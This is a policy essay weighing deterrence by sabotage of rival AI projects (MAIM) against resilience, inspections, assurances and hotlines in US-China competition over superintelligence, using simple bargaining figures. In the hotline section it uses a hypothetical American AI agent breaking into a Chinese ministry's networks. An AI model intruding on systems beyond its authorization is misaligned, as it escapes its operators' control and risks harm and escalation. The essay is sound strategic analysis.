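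The RAND critics raise a different problem, which would remain even if sabotage worked well. Sabotage would leave a state little worse off than giving in to the threat, because it would lose its project either way. Suppose an undisturbed race is worth 10 to a country and giving up is worth 6. If sabotage also left it with 6, racing with a 90 per cent chance of being sabotaged would still be worth 6.4 on average, so the country would race. If sabotage left it with 5, because it had wasted its investment, racing would be worth only 5.5 and it would give up.

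A saboteur could increase the loss by attacking other targets, but this would be deterrence by punishment rather than by denial. Abecassis points out that strategists usually consider denial more stable. States relying on MAIM may therefore have to choose between threats too mild to deter a determined state and threats severe enough to start the war MAIM is meant to prevent.

In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM can be useful without stopping a project. A state that expected its rivals to sabotage automated research in particular might choose a safer and slower method. A state that raced anyway would have to spend heavily on protection. If it also refused to negotiate, its rivals would have good evidence of its intentions.

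Rivals who treated strong security as proof of hostility would often be mistaken, because a laboratory would protect its computers from criminals, and from competitors who wanted to copy its models, even if its government had no intention of dominating anyone.

### Whether the threats would stay limited

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* (February 2026), Mazarr recalls that his and his co-authors' main objection to MAIM was that it would lock both countries into threatening war over ambiguous events. They feared a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". A state would also have a reason to hurry, because reaching superintelligence before its rival struck might allow it to block the attack.

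Hendrycks and Khoja answer that these dangers come from the race itself, because poor information and sudden breakthroughs would push frightened governments towards early attacks under any policy. A country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer outright war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models. A known series of steps short of war would give such a country something to try first. Hendrycks and Khoja also reject RAND's description of the threats as "unilateral and coercive", because they see the state seeking total dominance as the aggressor and the saboteur as defending itself.

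Governments would be afraid even if nobody had proposed MAIM, but an official policy of sabotage could add to the fear. To carry out the threat quickly, a state would probably have to break into its rival's data centres in advance and leave malicious software there. If the rival found the software, it would not know whether an attack was days away or not currently planned. The economist Thomas Schelling described this kind of danger in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), using the example of an armed householder and an armed burglar who meet at night. Neither may want to shoot, but each may do so out of fear that the other is about to.

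Secrecy can also keep sabotage from working as a warning. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford compares MAIM with nuclear deterrence and questions, among other things, whether a victim would know who had attacked it. Hendrycks and Khoja say this does not matter, because the risk of sabotage can discourage a project whoever is responsible. But they also want early attacks to serve as a warning to a rival that it has gone too far. Engineers may mistake anonymous sabotage for a software fault, in which case their government would not know it had been warned. Claiming responsibility would make the warning clear, but it would also show the victim whom to retaliate against.

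### Resilience instead of threats

Mazarr's alternative, which he calls Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts. The United States and China would formally commit not to attack each other's AI projects. The United States would collect much better intelligence on foreign AI and on accidents and misuse. It would keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. Most importantly, it would prepare its data centres, infrastructure and population to withstand attacks and other disasters involving AI.

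He bases this on a forecast that superintelligence will arrive in many small steps, unevenly across fields, and by several technical routes. Discoveries would still need testing, and factories would need time to make new products. No single moment would give one country complete dominance. He expects a growing series of smaller emergencies, such as an attack on infrastructure or a terrorist's attempt to make a new pathogen, which neither country could prevent by bombing the other's data centres.

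*The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) proposes a related approach. It calls for the United States to make its AI industry more resilient and to develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI weapons quickly. The aim is to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes, rather than to win the race or slow it down.

Nuclear planners used the phrase "ride out" for forces that could absorb a first strike and still retaliate. In the 1950s a RAND team led by Albert Wohlstetter warned that a surprise attack could destroy many American bombers at their overseas bases. The United States later put missiles in hardened silos and on submarines. A president with such forces did not have to launch them on an uncertain warning, because waiting would not leave the country defenceless. Resilience could similarly allow leaders to wait when they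 receive an alarming but doubtful report about a rival's AI.

Resilience can reduce the motive for a preventive attack without relying on the other side's promises. If the United States protects and spreads out its data centres, China gains less by attacking them. If China can protect its own government, economy and nuclear forces, it has less to fear from an American breakthrough.

The table shows the effect of protecting the data centres, using the earlier illustration in which the weaker state would lose 9 from a coming shift. An attack that only delays the shift lets the attacker keep its present share of the good for a while longer. Each figure is the largest loss the attacker could suffer from attacking and still find the attack worthwhile.

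| How long a successful attack delays the shift | If success is certain | If success has an even chance |
|---|---|---|
| 20 periods | 5.8 | 2.9 |
| 10 periods | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 5 periods | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 periods | 0.9 | 0.4 |

Spare chips, stored copies of models and staff who know how to rebuild would shorten the delay caused by an attack, and better defences would make the attack less likely to succeed. Together they could make attacking irrational even for a government certain that the shift in power was coming. This works only if the attacker knows about at least some of the preparations, since a secret backup site would help the victim recover but would not discourage the attack.

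The other benefit is that a weaker country becomes more confident it could survive a rival's lead, which makes peace after the shift more valuable to it. China could gain this confidence without American permission, for example by keeping more missile submarines at sea or disconnecting important systems from outside networks. Brian Jackson of RAND argued in July 2026 that a country that loses the race to advanced AI might still pull ahead later if it copes better with AI's dangers. Leaders who believed this would have less reason to treat second place as permanent.

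### Objections to relying on resilience

Mazarr's argument depends heavily on his forecast of gradual progress. His strategy seems less suited to a fast shift in power, which is the greatest danger in the bargaining model. He accepts that governments might come to believe in a sudden breakthrough, but hopes that resilience and continued investment would keep them calm. An anonymous blog review, *Analytical Evaluation Report* (2026), raises this objection to Frelinger and Mueller, arguing that a country might get through the transition only to find that it could never catch up with its rival.

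The objection is weaker for nuclear weapons, which could still protect a country that had fallen years behind in AI. How well resilience could protect a country after a rapid breakthrough therefore depends largely on whether its second-strike forces would survive it.

The same blog suggests that American resilience could also alarm China, since Beijing might see new defences as preparation for a confrontation. That suspicion would be reasonable for missile defence, but protecting data centres and power stations from hackers does little to weaken a nuclear response.

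The cost of resilience is harder to judge. The blog calls burdens such as slower, dispersed training a tax on innovation. But much of the spending would also protect the country from criminals, terrorists and accidents. Unlike a stockpile of malicious software, it would be worthwhile even if China never considered an attack.

Resilience also conflicts with two other measures, MAIM and verified limits. MAIM requires AI projects to stay vulnerable, and Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden them in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. Verified limits require inspectors to know where the chips are, but Mazarr's methods for resilience include hiding and dispersing parts of the AI industry. A government that wanted both resilience and inspections would have to declare its sites and rely on protecting and duplicating them.

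### A threat needs an assurance

Schelling argued in *Arms and Influence* (1966) that a deterrent threat contains an assurance. The threat "one more step and I shoot" can deter only if the listener believes that stopping will bring safety, because someone who expects to be shot anyway has no reason to stop.

An example shows how much the assurance matters. As before, an undisturbed race is worth 10 to a country and holding back in safety is worth 6. This time, severe sabotage would leave the country with 2 whether it had raced or not. If it trusts that holding back will keep it safe, a chance of sabotage just over 50 per cent if it races is enough to stop it from racing. If it sees a 40 per cent chance of sabotage even when it holds back, the chance if it races must exceed 70 per cent to stop it. If it expects sabotage whatever it does, no threat of this kind will stop it.

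President Kennedy combined threats with reassurance during the Cuban missile crisis. He demanded that the Soviet Union remove its missiles from Cuba, and American forces prepared to attack the sites. He also publicly offered a pledge not to invade the island and secretly promised to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles under the threat of attack, and he could point to the pledge as something he had gained in return.

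The United States could photograph the Soviet missiles leaving Cuba, so compliance was far easier to confirm than it would be under an AI agreement. A company can stop a training run, but its engineers keep their knowledge and could start again the next month. Any bargain over AI would have to last for years, so both the threat and the assurance would have to hold after the leaders who made them left office.

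Mazarr's proposed commitment not to attack AI projects and the threats in MAIM cannot both be unconditional. A government could instead promise not to interfere with a rival's AI as long as inspectors confirmed that the rival was keeping to an agreed limit. Hendrycks and Khoja might accept this, since they see threats as a route to verification and eventually enforceable agreements. Abecassis also recommends studying threats together with credible promises to share benefits. Hendrycks and Khoja disagree most sharply with Mazarr about the years before inspections exist.

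### Sabotage, inspections and hotlines

Hendrycks and Khoja think states will not rush to accept inspections without a strong reason, and that fear of sabotage could be one. Abecassis finds this circular, because a state cannot credibly threaten to punish a secret activity it cannot detect, yet it makes the threat to gain the access it needs for detection. The state could avoid this problem by threatening something visible, such as ordinary data centres or the wider economy. But few governments would give honest access under such blackmail, so the inspectors would have to distrust whatever they saw.

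Preparing to sabotage a site also gives its owner a reason to keep inspectors out. In January 1999, American newspapers reported that American intelligence had used United Nations inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services. The United States and Britain had bombed Iraq the month before. Iraq had long obstructed the inspectors, so the spying alone does not explain its behaviour, but the reports made its complaints harder to dismiss. If Washington openly planned to disable data centres' cooling systems, China would have similar grounds to suspect an inspector who mapped them.

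Threats of sabotage would also make the hotline less effective. In the earlier example of an American AI agent that broke into a Chinese ministry, a call backed by the agent's full records lowered China's suspicion that the intrusion was deliberate from 30 per cent to about 5 per cent. If the United States had an announced policy of infiltrating Chinese networks, China might begin at 70 per cent, and the same call would lower its suspicion only to 21 per cent. TIME's *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, an opinion article that supports MAIM, urges the United States to expand both its cyberattack capabilities and its surveillance of rival AI programmes. If this led to more deliberate intrusions, it would be harder to convince China that any given intrusion was an accident.

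Governments could limit this damage by agreeing to keep certain networks off limits, above all those that control nuclear weapons or carry messages between leaders. They could also choose inspectors from other countries and forbid them to share detailed site plans with any national intelligence agency. Such rules would be hard to enforce, but without them each new sabotage tool would make the cooperative measures less believable.

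### Whether reassurance needs a penalty

Abandoning every penalty would create the opposite danger because, as the earlier models of racing and secret arming showed, inspections don't deter a government that gains by cheating unless getting caught brings a penalty. Reassurance without penalties is safe only if both governments would rather hold back than win, and neither can be sure of the other's preference.

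Instead of sabotage, a state could penalize a breach by resuming its own research, restoring trade restrictions, or withholding chips and shared benefits. These penalties do not require planting malicious software in advance, and a government can reverse them if the alarm proves false. They are also easier to connect to a particular breach, which helps the penalized country understand what it must do to end them.

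The United States has more ways to punish cheating peacefully than China does. It can cut off China's supply of advanced chips, while a Chinese threat to resume racing would not deter an American government confident of winning. Chinese leaders might therefore see sabotage as their only serious response to American cheating. An agreement that gave China another response, such as control over American chips held in a third country, could reduce its reliance on sabotage. Washington would have to accept some vulnerability to Chinese pressure in exchange for a smaller risk of a Chinese attack.
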